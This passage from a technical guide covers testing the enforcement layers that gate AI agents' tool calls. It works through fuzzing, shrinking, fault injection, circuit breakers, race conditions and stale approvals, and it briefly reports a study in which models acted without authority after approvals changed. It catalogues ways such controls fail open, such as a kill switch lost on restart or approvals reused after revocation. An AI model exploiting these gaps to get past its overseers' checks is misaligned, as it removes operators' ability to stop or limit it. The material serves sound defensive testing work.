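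1. Pick an input from a pool, usually favoring inputs whose mutations have reached new code before.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the program on the result and record the branches.
4. If the input ran a branch that no input in the pool has run, add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 1.

An input that meets the first condition now stays in the pool, so later mutations only have to meet the second. Each stage takes about 1,000 attempts on that input if the program tests the conditions in separate branches.

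Coverage guides the search but doesn't show whether the layer made the right decision. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer for the tools that agents call, uses coverage to select the inputs to mutate and a separate oracle to look for violations. When the oracle finds one, ToFu saves the call that triggered it, the expected property, and the evidence.

The loop also tends to spend most of its time on code that is easy to reach. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes two remedies. AFLFast gives more mutations to inputs that take rare paths, while FairFuzz favors mutations that keep an input near a rare branch. Neither helps if a failure involves only common branches taken in an unusual order.

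### A failure that takes four operations

Suppose the toy layer stores approvals on disk but keeps the kill switch in memory. The operator approves a payment, then notices something suspicious and trips the kill switch. The layer's process restarts and reloads the approval from disk, but the switch is off again because its state was never saved. The agent asks to execute the payment, and the layer releases it.

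Unit tests of each operation would pass. "Approve" marks the call as approved, "trip kill switch" makes the layer refuse every action, "restart" restores everything that was on disk, and "execute" refuses calls that nobody approved. The defect appears only when a restart follows a trip, and it does damage only when an approved call is waiting. The restart erases the tripped state, which was in memory, but restores the approval from disk, so the agent can send the payment by trying again. If approvals had also been in memory, the restart would have erased them too, and no payment could go out until an operator approved one again.

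How often would a random generator produce this sequence? Assume that it picks each of the ten operations with equal probability, that the arguments are fixed, and that a payment is always waiting for approval. A run of 50 steps contains 50 − 4 + 1 = 47 windows of four consecutive steps, so 1,000 runs contain 47,000. The chance that a given window reads "approve, trip kill switch, restart, execute" is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The expected number of hits is therefore

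47,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.7,

and the chance of at least one hit is about 99 percent. The true number would be somewhat higher, because harmless operations can come between the four.

Now suppose that "execute" must also name the approved call, and that the generator guesses among 1,000 possible identifiers. The expected number of hits falls to 4.7 / 1,000, or about 0.005, and the harness would need about 213,000 runs to expect one hit. Real identifiers are often random 128-bit strings, which a generator has almost no chance of guessing.

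Coverage guidance doesn't solve this problem. When the layer wrongly releases the payment, it runs exactly the same branches as when it correctly releases an approved payment. The trip and the restart also run only code that earlier runs have covered. The fuzzer therefore discards the input because the failing run adds no new coverage.

A stronger oracle helps by comparing the state of the layer's kill switch with that of a reference model after every step. The harness then finds the defect as soon as a restart follows a trip, which takes two operations instead of four and doesn't require any identifier to match. In 1,000 runs there are 49,000 pairs of consecutive operations, each with a 1-in-100 chance of exposing the defect, so the expected number of hits is 490.

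### Reusing identifiers

A stateful generator reads identifiers from the layer's responses and uses them in later requests instead of guessing them. In *Pythia* (2020), a fuzzer for web services, a request that creates a resource is called its producer, and a request that needs the resource is called its consumer. In the toy layer, "request" produces a call identifier, and "approve", "execute", "report result", "retry" and "cancel" consume one. If four calls are open and the generator picks one at random for "execute", the expected number of hits is 4.7 / 4, or about 1.2, rather than 0.005.

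REST-ler builds its sequences one request at a time. It takes every valid sequence of length n − 1 and appends each request that needs only identifiers produced by earlier requests in that sequence. It fills in the remaining fields, runs the new sequence, and keeps it if the service accepts the last request. It then extends the kept sequences to length n + 1.

Atlidakis and colleagues tested both ideas on a small blog service with a planted bug. To trigger it, a client had to update a post and include a checksum that the service had returned earlier. The tests found the bug when they reused the identifiers and checksums that the service returned, but not when they treated these values as ordinary text. Dropping sequences that the service had refused then cut the number of tests from more than 4,600 to fewer than 800 without reducing code coverage. On GitLab, a much larger service for hosting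 code, longer sequences reached more code. In one group of requests, the lines covered beyond those run at startup rose from 498 with one request to 959 with two and 1,453 with three, but a fourth added only 33.

This method needs to change for an enforcement layer, because refusals are half of what the test has to check. With a web service, there is usually little reason to continue a sequence after a refused request. REST-ler drops a sequence that reuses an identifier that no longer works. On the toy layer, that would drop "execute" after "cancel", which a tester would want to continue. A refused request might also change the state by mistake, for example by charging the budget anyway, and only later steps would show it. The generator should therefore keep sequences that contain refusals, and deliberately send some identifiers that are canceled, already used, or from another agent.

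*Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) criticizes tools that infer these links with simple rules, because they often guess wrong about which request supplies which identifier. With only ten operations, a tester can write the links down by hand.

*RAVEN* (Eshghie, Mazura and Bartel, 2025) used random sequences to reproduce the August 2022 theft of about $190 million from the Nomad bridge. The bridge moved assets between blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Its smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, was supposed to process a message only after someone had proved it was genuine. The attackers exploited a faulty upgrade that had marked the value zero as a trusted proof. The contract also used zero for messages that nobody had proved, so every message appeared to have a proof.

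The invariant is that the contract processes a message only if someone has proved it. This has the same form as the toy layer's approval rule. The harness called upgrade, prove and process in random order with random arguments. Before each process call, it checked whether the message had been proved, and it recorded a violation if the contract processed an unproved message. The fuzzer found a violation and shrank it to two steps, an upgrade with the value zero followed by the processing of an unproved message.

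The harness contained no hints about Nomad, but it relied on its fuzzing tool's ordinary preference for boundary values such as zero. The upgrade takes a 256-bit value, and a generator that picked uniformly would almost never pick zero. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, because they had searched incident reports for a case that matched one of their invariants, and they gave the fuzzer only the three relevant operations. The result shows that a short invariant and a simple generator can expose a very costly defect, but not that someone would have written that invariant before the theft.

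Writing a good harness takes much of the effort in fuzzing, and AI agents have begun to do it. *Wake 5* (2026) describes a smart-contract audit in which human auditors spent 17 person-days on fuzzing and found six critical problems and one of medium severity. Two agents wrote their own harnesses for the same task. One reported four critical problems after running for 84 hours, and the other reported five after 28 hours. Agents may copy a program's mistakes into their invariants by restating what its code does, and the paper leaves open how reliably they avoid this.

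### Replaying a run

The harness has to reproduce a violation before anyone can study it. Shafique and colleagues replayed every failure AFL++ reported before counting it, because some depended on timing or machine state and did not recur consistently.

A seed reproduces a run only while the generator stays the same. If a developer adds an eleventh operation, the same random numbers select different operations, so an old seed produces a different run. The harness therefore saves the list of operations as well as the seed. It should also start every run with a fresh instance of the enforcement layer and give each run its own seed, so that a tester can replay run 731 without replaying the 730 before it.

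Saved identifiers cause a similar problem. The layer may issue new ones on every run, so a saved step such as "execute call 8f3a" fails on replay. The harness should instead save a reference, such as "execute the call that step 9 created", and fill in the current identifier each time. Shrinking also needs these references, because removing early steps can change the identifiers that later steps receive.

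### Shrinking with delta debugging

A failing run of 50 steps may contain only five that matter. A standard way to find them is delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). The algorithm removes parts of the input and checks whether the failure remains. Let c be the failing sequence and n the number of pieces, which starts at 2:

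1. Cut c into n pieces of about equal length.
2. Run each piece alone. If one still fails, make it the new c, set n to 2, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run c without each piece in turn. If one of these runs still fails, make it the new c, lower n by one (but not below 2), and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, if n is smaller than the number of steps in c, double n, up to that number, and return to step 1.
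5. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the fuzzer finds the kill-switch failure in a run of 16 steps. The first eight deal with an earlier search. The rest are:

- 9: request a payment
- 10: request a search
- 11: approve the payment
- 12: cancel the search
- 13: trip the kill switch
- 14: request an email, which the layer refuses
- 15: restart
- 16: execute the payment

If the harness has removed the step that created a call, it skips any later step that refers to that call. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

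| n | What the harness runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steps 1–8, then steps 9–16 | Steps 9–16 still fail; 8 steps left |
| 2 | Steps 9–12, then steps 13–16 | No failure |
| 4 | Each pair of steps alone, then the run without each pair | No failure |
| 8 | Each step alone, then the run without each step | Still fails without step 10; 7 left |
| 7 | The run without each step | Still fails without step 12; 6 left |
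| 6 | The run without each step | Still fails without step 14; 5 left |
| 5 | The run without each step | No failure; stop |

The reduced sequence is request, approve, trip kill switch, restart, execute. The last four are the operations from the calculation, in which the request was assumed. If the harness caches results to avoid repeating runs, the reduction takes 33 short runs, compared with 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 steps.

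Every remaining step is necessary. Without the approval, the layer blocks the payment. Without the trip, the payment is legitimate, and without the restart, the switch still works. The algorithm guarantees only that removing any single step makes the failure disappear, so it can miss a shorter failing run found only by removing two steps together. The harness can then shrink the arguments in the same way, for example by trying a payment of 1 unit instead of 60.

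A shortened sequence must count as still failing only if it violates the same invariant as the original. If any violation counted, the algorithm could replace the kill-switch defect with an unrelated budget defect that needs fewer steps, and the original defect would disappear from the report. When a failure depends on timing, one run without a violation doesn't prove that the removed step was needed to cause the failure, so the harness has to run each shortened sequence several times.

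A fuzzer often finds the same defect hundreds of times. REST-ler adds a failing request sequence to an existing group if it ends with a sequence that already caused a failure. In five hours of tests on GitLab, this left four groups to examine. One contained just two requests, which created a project and then submitted a change to it with an empty branch name. Two defects can share an ending, though, so a developer still has to trace each group to the faulty code.

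### From a failing run to a regression test

The five steps show how to trigger the failure, and a developer can now find its cause, which is that the layer never writes the kill switch to disk. The fix is to write it there before confirming to the operator that the switch is on, and to read it back at startup. The shrunk run then becomes a regression test, a fixed test that developers run after every change to make sure an old defect has not returned:

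```
def test_kill_switch_survives_restart():
    layer, payments = start_layer()
    call = layer.request("pay", cost=1)
    layer.approve(call)
    layer.trip_kill_switch()
    layer = restart(layer)
    layer.execute(call)
    assert payments.received == []
```

The test contains no seed and no random choices, so it still tests the same thing when the generator changes. It checks the stand-in for the payment service instead of the layer's answer, for the same reason that the oracle does. The developer should run it on the old version first, because if it passes there, it doesn't reproduce the defect.

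This test would also accept a layer that refuses every payment after a restart, so a second test should repeat the steps, reset the layer, request and approve a new payment, and check that it goes out. The sequence is also worth keeping as a starting input for mutation, because a developer who forgot to store the kill switch may have forgotten to store other state. Small changes to the sequence, such as replacing the trip with a policy change that removes "pay" from the list, will test for that.

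## Breaking the parts the enforcement layer depends on

The kill-switch failure needed only a restart, one of the generator's ten operations. Other failures start in the components around the layer, for example when a policy store stops responding or a disk fills up. Waiting for such failures on a live system is impractical because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about faults in the messages between agents. The harness therefore puts a thin wrapper around each component the layer depends on, which normally passes everything through. When the generator picks a fault, the wrapper returns an error, holds back or alters the reply, or stops the component.

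### What can fail and how the layer should respond

Suppose the toy layer now reads its rules from a separate policy store, uses an identity service to check who sent or approved a request, and expires approvals after 30 minutes.

| Dependency | Faults to inject | Correct response | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy store | Crash, timeout, error message, truncated rule list, out-of-date rules | Refuse until a complete and current policy arrives | The layer reads an empty list as "nothing forbidden" |
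| Identity service | Timeout, error message, malformed reply, out-of-date permissions | Refuse, and accept no approval from an unconfirmed person | An unknown caller gets the rights of a default user |
| Clock | Jump forward, jump back, standstill | Measure elapsed time with a counter that never runs backward; refuse if an approval's age is uncertain | An expired approval works again after a jump back |
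| Log and stored state | Full disk, rejected write, half-written entry | Write first, then release the call | The action runs although its log entry failed |
| Network | Lost request, lost reply, delay, duplicate message | Refuse if no decision arrives; report "unknown" if the tool's reply never arrives | The layer reports a lost reply as a failure, and the agent pays again |
| The layer's own process | Crash, hang, lack of memory | Let nothing through while the process is down; reload all state at restart | The calling program skips the check when the layer doesn't answer |

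The same fault can be harmless for one kind of rule and dangerous for another. Losing the last ten lines of a list of allowed tools makes the layer refuse too much, while losing them from a list of forbidden recipients makes it permit too much.

The effect of a crash also depends on when it happens. To execute a call, the toy layer reads the policy, checks the approval, writes the charge, writes the log entry and releases the call. A crash can come before, between or after these five steps, so six runs cover every position. A crash between the charge and the log entry leaves the agent charged 60 units for a payment that never went out, which wastes budget but violates no invariant. A crash between the log entry and the release leaves a log entry for a payment that never happened. The restarted layer can't determine whether the payment went out, so it should record the outcome as unknown.

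An enforcement layer should refuse a payment if it can't save the new state to disk, but it should turn on the kill switch even if the save fails. If an operator trips the switch while the disk is full, a layer that treats all operations alike returns an error and leaves the switch off. The safe response is to turn the switch on in memory and warn the operator that a restart may undo it.

Developers can get some injectors from existing tools. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes Chaos Mesh, an established tool that injects process, network, disk and clock faults into Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Bernstein's toolkit can kill an agent mid-task, imitate a model provider's "too many requests" reply, remove a file, or fill the disk. Wrappers suit fuzzing better because they act within milliseconds and can inject a fault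 between two particular steps. In Java programs, ChaosMachine targets exception handlers, the code that runs after an error. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), which introduced ChaosMachine, cites a finding that bad exception handling causes up to 92 percent of critical failures.

### One payment during a policy-store timeout

Here are two versions of the toy layer's "execute" operation, reduced to the policy check:

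```
# Fail-closed
def execute(call):
    try:
        policy = policy_store.read(timeout=2)
        allowed = policy.permits(call)
    except Exception:
        allowed = False
    if allowed:
        release(call)

# Fail-open
def execute(call):
    allowed = True
    try:
        policy = policy_store.read(timeout=2)
        allowed = policy.permits(call)
    except Exception:
        log("could not read the policy")
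    if allowed:
        release(call)
```

Suppose an operator approves a payment of 60 units, becomes suspicious, and takes "pay" off the list of allowed tools. The agent then asks to execute the payment, and the harness makes the policy store hang. After two seconds `read` raises an error, so neither version calls `permits`. The fail-closed version sets `allowed` to false and refuses the payment. The fail-open version writes to the log but leaves `allowed` set to true from its first line of code, so it releases the payment.

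That payment violates two invariants, because its tool is no longer on the list and the layer permitted a call whose check had failed. If the operator had left "pay" on the list, the payment would have been legitimate, and only the invariant about failed checks would have exposed the defect.

The two versions behave identically while the store works, so only a test that injects a fault can distinguish them. The programmer may have seen `allowed = True` as a harmless starting value.

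The fail-closed version also has to catch every kind of error. If it caught only timeouts, a truncated reply would cause a parsing error that escapes `execute`, and the calling program might respond by running the tool directly. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from a language model, warns against this fallback, in which a controller carries out the model's raw command merely because the authorization component has crashed. That component therefore has to be a mandatory part of the path to the motors.

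*PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than 10 seconds, is unreachable, returns something other than valid JSON, or returns a decision that the program doesn't recognize. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Testing the 10-second timeout 10,000 times in real time would take almost 28 hours. A test harness can avoid the wait by replacing the layer's clock with a simulated one and advancing it.

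### Wrong data that looks right

Fail-closed handling works only when the layer detects a problem. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a language model helps decide whether each tool call is safe. The layer refuses the call if the model is unavailable, but this rule does not help when the model returns a wrong probability in a valid format. The design relies on a calibration check at startup and a separate set of fixed rules for that case.

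A stale policy causes the same problem. Suppose the operator removes "pay" from the list of allowed actions, but the layer reads from a copy of the store that has not received the change. The check finishes without an error and the payment goes out. The harness can detect this because it keeps its own record of the list.

One remedy is for the layer to refuse calls if it hasn't confirmed the policy's version with the main store in the last 60 seconds. A removed tool can then still work for up to a minute, so the tester has to either allow for that minute in the invariant or treat it as a violation. If the removal has to take effect at once, the layer must check every call with the main store, and it stops working whenever it can't reach that store. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction about state that several agents share: most policies only need all copies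 to agree eventually, while the most sensitive ones may need every read to be current, which requires more coordination.

### Circuit breakers

If the policy store is down for five minutes, a layer that keeps asking it has to wait for a timeout on every request. A circuit breaker is a small piece of code in front of a dependency that avoids these waits. It has three states:

- **Closed:** Calls go through to the dependency. After a set number of consecutive failures, say five, the breaker opens.
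- **Open:** The breaker reports a failure immediately, without calling the dependency. After a pause of, say, 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

With a two-second timeout, 100 requests sent one after another during an outage would wait 200 seconds in total. With the breaker, the first five wait a total of 10 seconds, and the rest get an immediate answer except for an occasional trial call.

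The word "open" can be confusing here because an open breaker cuts the layer off from the policy store, while a fail-open layer lets actions through. A fail-closed layer should refuse actions while its breaker is open, because it can't read the current policy.

A programmer can often specify a fallback value for the breaker to return while it is open. If that value is "allow", the layer correctly refuses the first five requests of the outage and then releases the sixth. A single injected timeout doesn't open the breaker, so the harness has to keep some faults active long enough to open it. The harness should then restore the store, advance the clock by 30 seconds and check that the next legitimate call goes out. If the breaker measures its pause by the time of day, a fault that sets the clock back an hour keeps the breaker open for an extra hour.

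Some breakers monitor the agent instead of a dependency. The reliability package in Microsoft's toolkit has one breaker per agent, according to Microsoft's *Agent SRE*. A breaker can trip when its agent uses up its allowance for errors or exceeds its cost limit.

### What refusing costs

When a fail-closed layer fails, it also stops the agent. In *Governed MCP*, a single failure of the model stops every tool call on the system until the model recovers. Even when it works, the model classifies one call at a time and takes about 360 milliseconds for each, which limits the system to fewer than three calls a second. One agent that floods it with requests could therefore delay all the others.

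Each dependency adds to the downtime. If every action needs the policy store, the identity service and the log, and each works 99.9 percent of the time independently, all three are up 0.999³ ≈ 99.7 percent of the time. The agent cannot act for about 2.2 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes if it needed only one of them. A second copy of each component would in theory cut this to about eight seconds, but copies that load the same broken policy file fail together.

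*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls fail-closed the only acceptable default wherever regulation requires the layer's guarantees, and recommends redundancy and health monitoring to keep outages short. For physical machines, though, stopping can itself be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), whose enforcement layer for robots halts all actions if it crashes, acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical operations. *AuthGuard-R* authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position and calling a person. A separate policy permits each of them only under narrow conditions. The harness should test that these actions still work while the main check is down and that all other actions stay blocked.

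*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) varies the response with the risk. If the safety check takes too long, the layer blocks high-risk actions, but it may let lower-risk ones through as long as it logs and escalates them. Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker that puts the whole deployment into a degraded mode. Letting lower-risk actions through keeps more of the agent working, but it gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down. For example, a web search may seem low-risk but can leak confidential data if the agent includes it in the query. The scheme also needs a risk list and a log that still work during the outage, so a test should take down the log together with the safety check.

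### Microsoft's chaos tutorial

*Chaos Testing Your AI Agents with Agent SRE* is Microsoft's tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit. It has four short programs that call the toolkit's policy evaluator, the component that checks a tool call against the rules.

| Pattern | What the program does | Result the tutorial expects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tool | Makes 25 searches with a tool that waits a tenth of a second each time | 20 searches succeed and 5 meet a refusal |
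| Failing tool | Makes 23 calls and returns an error for about 30 percent of the permitted ones | The evaluator refuses every file deletion and nothing else |
| Conflicting policy | Adds a policy that allows file deletion at a lower priority | The evaluator still refuses the deletion |
| Exhausted limit | Makes 30 searches in a row | At most 20 searches go through |

In all four programs, the evaluator works normally. The delays and errors affect the tool, while the conflicting policy and the call limit are ordinary inputs. Even the slow-tool program doesn't test a timeout, because it sets no time limit.

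The expected limit of 20 calls is also doubtful. The programs give the evaluator the tool's name but no running total. The last program adds a call number, but no rule in the policy mentions it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, requires the evaluator to check the rules in order of priority and apply the first match, which doesn't involve counting. A separate component intercepts tool calls and compares the count with the limit. Microsoft's *Policy Engine*, another tutorial, instead writes the limit as a rule about a `tool_call_count` field, which the calling program has to supply. According to the Strands documentation, the toolkit's adapter for that agent framework similarly counts the calls and passes the totals to the evaluator.

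An evaluator that followed the specification would therefore allow all 30 searches. It might also allow the file deletion, because the tutorial's policy file puts its rules and defaults under a heading that the specification doesn't define, and the specification requires programs to ignore unknown fields. Under a strict reading, the policy is then empty, and the default action is "allow". The released code may differ from the draft specification, so developers who adapt the tutorial should first confirm that it produces the expected refusals.

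Relying on the caller for the count creates another weakness. Under the specification, a condition on a missing field evaluates to false without raising an error. Microsoft's sample production policy denies a call when `tool_call_count` is greater than 5, so if the counter fails and the field is missing, this rule never applies. Another rule permits and logs every call that names a tool, and it applies before the evaluator reaches the policy's default, which is to deny. Because no error occurred, fail-closed handling doesn't block the call either. The metamorphic test that leaves information out of a request would expose this gap if it also left out the count.

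Microsoft does intend the evaluator to fail closed. Its design record, *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026), requires a refusal after any evaluation error and rules out a setting to change this. Otherwise an attacker could bypass every rule by causing errors, for example with malformed fields. A faulty rule will therefore block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it. Microsoft accepts this because such refusals are easy to notice, while wrongly allowed actions may go undetected.

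The draft specification applies this principle inconsistently. If no rule matches a call, the evaluator can consult external policy engines. One passage requires a refusal when there is an error communicating with an engine. Another requires the evaluator to skip any engine that returns an error and, if they all do, to apply the default action, which is "allow" unless the policy changes it. The evaluator would then refuse the call if an engine crashed with an exception, but could approve it if the engine caught its own timeout and returned an error message.

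A fifth program could test this by registering one external engine, making it return an error, and requesting a tool that no rule mentions. A sixth could start the evaluator with an empty policy folder, since the draft makes "allow" the default when there is no policy.

### Tools that test the agent

Most fault injectors for agents test how well the agent handles faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a proxy between an agent and its tools. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. The proxy can corrupt a tool's reply, replace it with an error message, delay it or withhold it. To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. Error messages made up 71 percent of the mix, and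 91 percent of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every later matching call.

Two models attempted 25 tasks in each of three agent frameworks, repeating each task three times. When the proxy injected faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The mix of faults is harsher than everyday conditions because people mostly report persistent faults, although 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition received no faults.

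*AgentCheck* makes a more controlled comparison by recording a run with working tools, then replaying the same tool replies with one changed. Across 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault, the best of five agent configurations passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Agents had the most trouble with replies that looked normal but were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success after a timeout from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no mitigation raised it beyond 3 or 4 in 10 when the data was out of date.

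AgentChaos alters the model's replies instead of the tools' replies. Its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault configurations and reports that success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points. According to the page, truncated and empty replies did more harm than the most drastic faults because they spread through the system unnoticed. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) also inject faults into messages between agents. In one multi-agent system, delaying a single message by one second lengthened runs by 59 seconds on average but by a median of only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the average.

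None of these tools makes the policy store, the log or the enforcement layer itself fail. An injected tool fault takes effect only after a layer has decided on the call. Measuring task success would also wrongly favor fail-open layers, because during a policy-store outage an agent behind one can finish its task, while an agent behind a fail-closed layer cannot.

The injectors also tend to leave out the case that matters most for payments, where a payment completes but the reply is lost, so retrying could make the payment twice. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents in 1,280 episodes. In a part of the experiment with injected faults, a simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and a more elaborate one from 35 of 52. But the injector simulates a timeout by returning the error without running the tool, so retrying after a simulated timeout is always safe.

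### When the policy engine itself fails

One informal experiment did disable the component that makes the decision. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Satcha describes a Python program with three layers around a language model. One looks for known attack patterns, another scores the risk and applies the policy, and the last checks whether the decision matches the expected behavior. In some of the 73 tests, Satcha simulated a failure of the policy engine in the middle of an attack, and the last layer still refused the request.

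This is weak evidence. Satcha tested their own prototype, and the post doesn't report how many tests included the simulated failure. It also doesn't report whether harmless requests still went through, so the last layer may have refused everything. The post has an automated rejection notice citing the forum's rule against text written with a language model.

The experiment is still worth repeating with a stronger oracle, because a later layer helps only if it can work without the component that failed. If both layers read their rules from the same policy store, one timeout in that store disables both checks. The harness should make each shared dependency fail, as well as each layer.

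## Races, retries and stale approvals

So far, every run has sent the toy layer one operation at a time. A real layer may serve several agents, or one agent that sends several calls at once, so its operations overlap. The layer can then break its own rules even though every component is working. A race is a defect that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular order, so the same inputs can pass in one run and fail in the next. An ordinary test usually runs the operations in a harmless order, and repeating the test tends to produce the same order.

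### Two payments and one budget

Suppose the budget is 100 units, the operator has approved two payments of 60, and the agent submits both for execution at the same time. For each payment, the layer reads the balance, compares it with the cost, writes the new balance and releases the payment.

| Moment | What the layer does | Stored balance | Units paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 for payment A | 100 | 0 |
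| 2 | Reads 100 for payment B | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | Finds 60 ≤ 100, writes 40, releases A | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | Finds 60 ≤ 100, writes 40, releases B | 40 | 120 |

The payment service has now paid out 120 units, while the layer's record shows 40 left. If A had finished before B started, the layer would have read 40 when checking B and refused it. A unit test that runs the payments one after the other will always pass.

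The repair is to check and debit the balance in one atomic step, which means that no other operation can come between the two. In a SQL database, one statement can do both:

```
UPDATE budget SET balance = balance - 60 WHERE balance >= 60
```

If two of these statements arrive together, the database makes one wait, and that one then finds a balance of 40 and changes nothing. The layer releases a payment only if its statement changed the balance. A lock inside the layer's process would also work, but only until someone starts a second copy to handle more traffic. The harness should therefore run as many copies as the real deployment does.

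Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, measured this race with 256 transfers competing for a budget that allowed 50. The unprotected program read the team's spending, checked the rule, and then made the transfer. About 80 transfers went through, whether the rule ran in ordinary code or in Cedar. Cedar applied the rule correctly, but the total it received was out of date. Three repairs each allowed exactly 50 transfers: one lock around the whole system, a hand-written database transaction, and their own system, MasuGate, which locks only the data that an operation's policy and effect depend on. The single lock was slower than MasuGate when operations took longer. With 10 milliseconds of work per operation and 16 separate budgets, it completed 53 operations a second, compared with 86 for MasuGate.

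Overlapping operations also complicate the oracle, because a reference model processes one operation at a time and its answer depends on which payment it processes first. Under Peng and Wu's correctness condition, policy-state serializability, a result is correct if processing the operations one at a time, in some order, would give the same decisions, effects and final state. An operation that finished before another began must also come first in that order. The harness runs the model on the two payments in both orders. Each order allows only one payment, so releasing both is a violation. Five overlapping operations can have 120 orders, so a harness should overlap only a few at a time.

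### When the facts change after the check

In the budget race, the layer checks a value, another operation changes it, and the layer acts on the old value. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use defect. The gap between the check and the action can last hours if a person has to approve the action.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent executed, so they were not timing defects.

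Careful agents only partly reduce the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a prompt that rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the current state immediately before acting. This prompt and two other countermeasures together cut the share of runs with such flaws from 12 to 8 percent, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Santos-Grueiro also found that all five models tested mostly acted without authority when nobody told them that an approval had changed, even when they could have looked it up.

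The layer therefore has to check again at the commit boundary, Santos-Grueiro's term for the last point where the system can still withhold an effect. That check and the effect must form one atomic step. The simplest check refuses the action if anything has changed, but many changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such checks block safe actions.

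The researchers defined 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one example, an agent wants to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before the write, either the validation result changes to "failed" or someone updates an audit field. Both changes raise the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe. They applied the same actions to a PostgreSQL database under different guards, and a separate program judged the resulting writes.

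| Guard | When it blocks the action | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version | The record's version number has changed | 80% |
| Condition | A stated safety condition is no longer true | 0% |

Each of the three guards went through 3,520 scripted trials, and none allowed an unsafe write. The 80 percent figure reflects how many of the test's harmless changes touched the record itself, so it doesn't predict the rate in a real deployment.

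The condition guard looks best in these trials, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has written into its conditions. The researchers added five dangers that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the guard missed all five. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record and missed the two that changed other tables. It also needs a version number from a reliable source. When it used the number in the agent's proposal, 4.9 percent of decisions across three models led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the runtime supplied the number it had recorded when the record was read, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

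The study also shows why ordinary tests miss these defects. One version of the program checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step. When the harness placed each change between the two steps, 45.5 percent of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. When up to 16 other writers made changes at random times, the rate never exceeded 0.2 percent. The gap lasted well under a millisecond, so few changes fell into it.

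Putting the authorization decision in a separate service created a similar gap. If a revocation arrived after the service had approved a write but before the write happened, the write still went through. Any enforcement layer that runs in a different process from the tool has this risk. One remedy is for the tool to check, as part of the write, that the approval is still valid.

Checking again prevents the violation, but it can waste the operator's work. Suppose the operator takes ten minutes to approve a payment of 60 units, and another payment of 60 goes out in the meantime. The layer has to refuse the approved payment because only 40 units are left. In Peng and Wu's tests, competing transfers used up the budget while approvals were pending, and a second check invalidated every approval. Reserving the money when the request entered review preserved all of them. But an agent could then reserve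 the whole budget for requests it never executes, so reservations need an expiry time, and the harness should test an approval that arrives just after the reservation expires.

### Acting twice after a retry

When the agent retries a payment whose reply was lost, the toy layer relies on the call's original identifier to keep the tool from paying twice. This makes the request idempotent, meaning sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

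The budget invariant counts distinct calls, so it can't detect a repeated payment. The harness needs another invariant requiring that the stand-in for the payment service carry out each call at most once. To test this, the harness should sometimes make the stand-in drop its reply after carrying out a call.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested this with ten kinds of faults, running 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The trials replayed 96 recorded model responses, and a separate record on the tool's side showed what had actually happened. In 200 trials on each system, Xu either crashed the program after the tool had acted or delivered a request twice. Three simpler designs each repeated the action in 117 of these trials. The full design, which gave every action a fixed identifier that the tool checked, did not repeat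 the action in any of them.

The full design also had a recovery step that queried the tool after a crash to check whether it had acted on a given identifier. Without that step, the program still caused no repeats, but in all 100 trials where it crashed after the tool had acted, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An agent in that position can't tell the user whether the payment went through.

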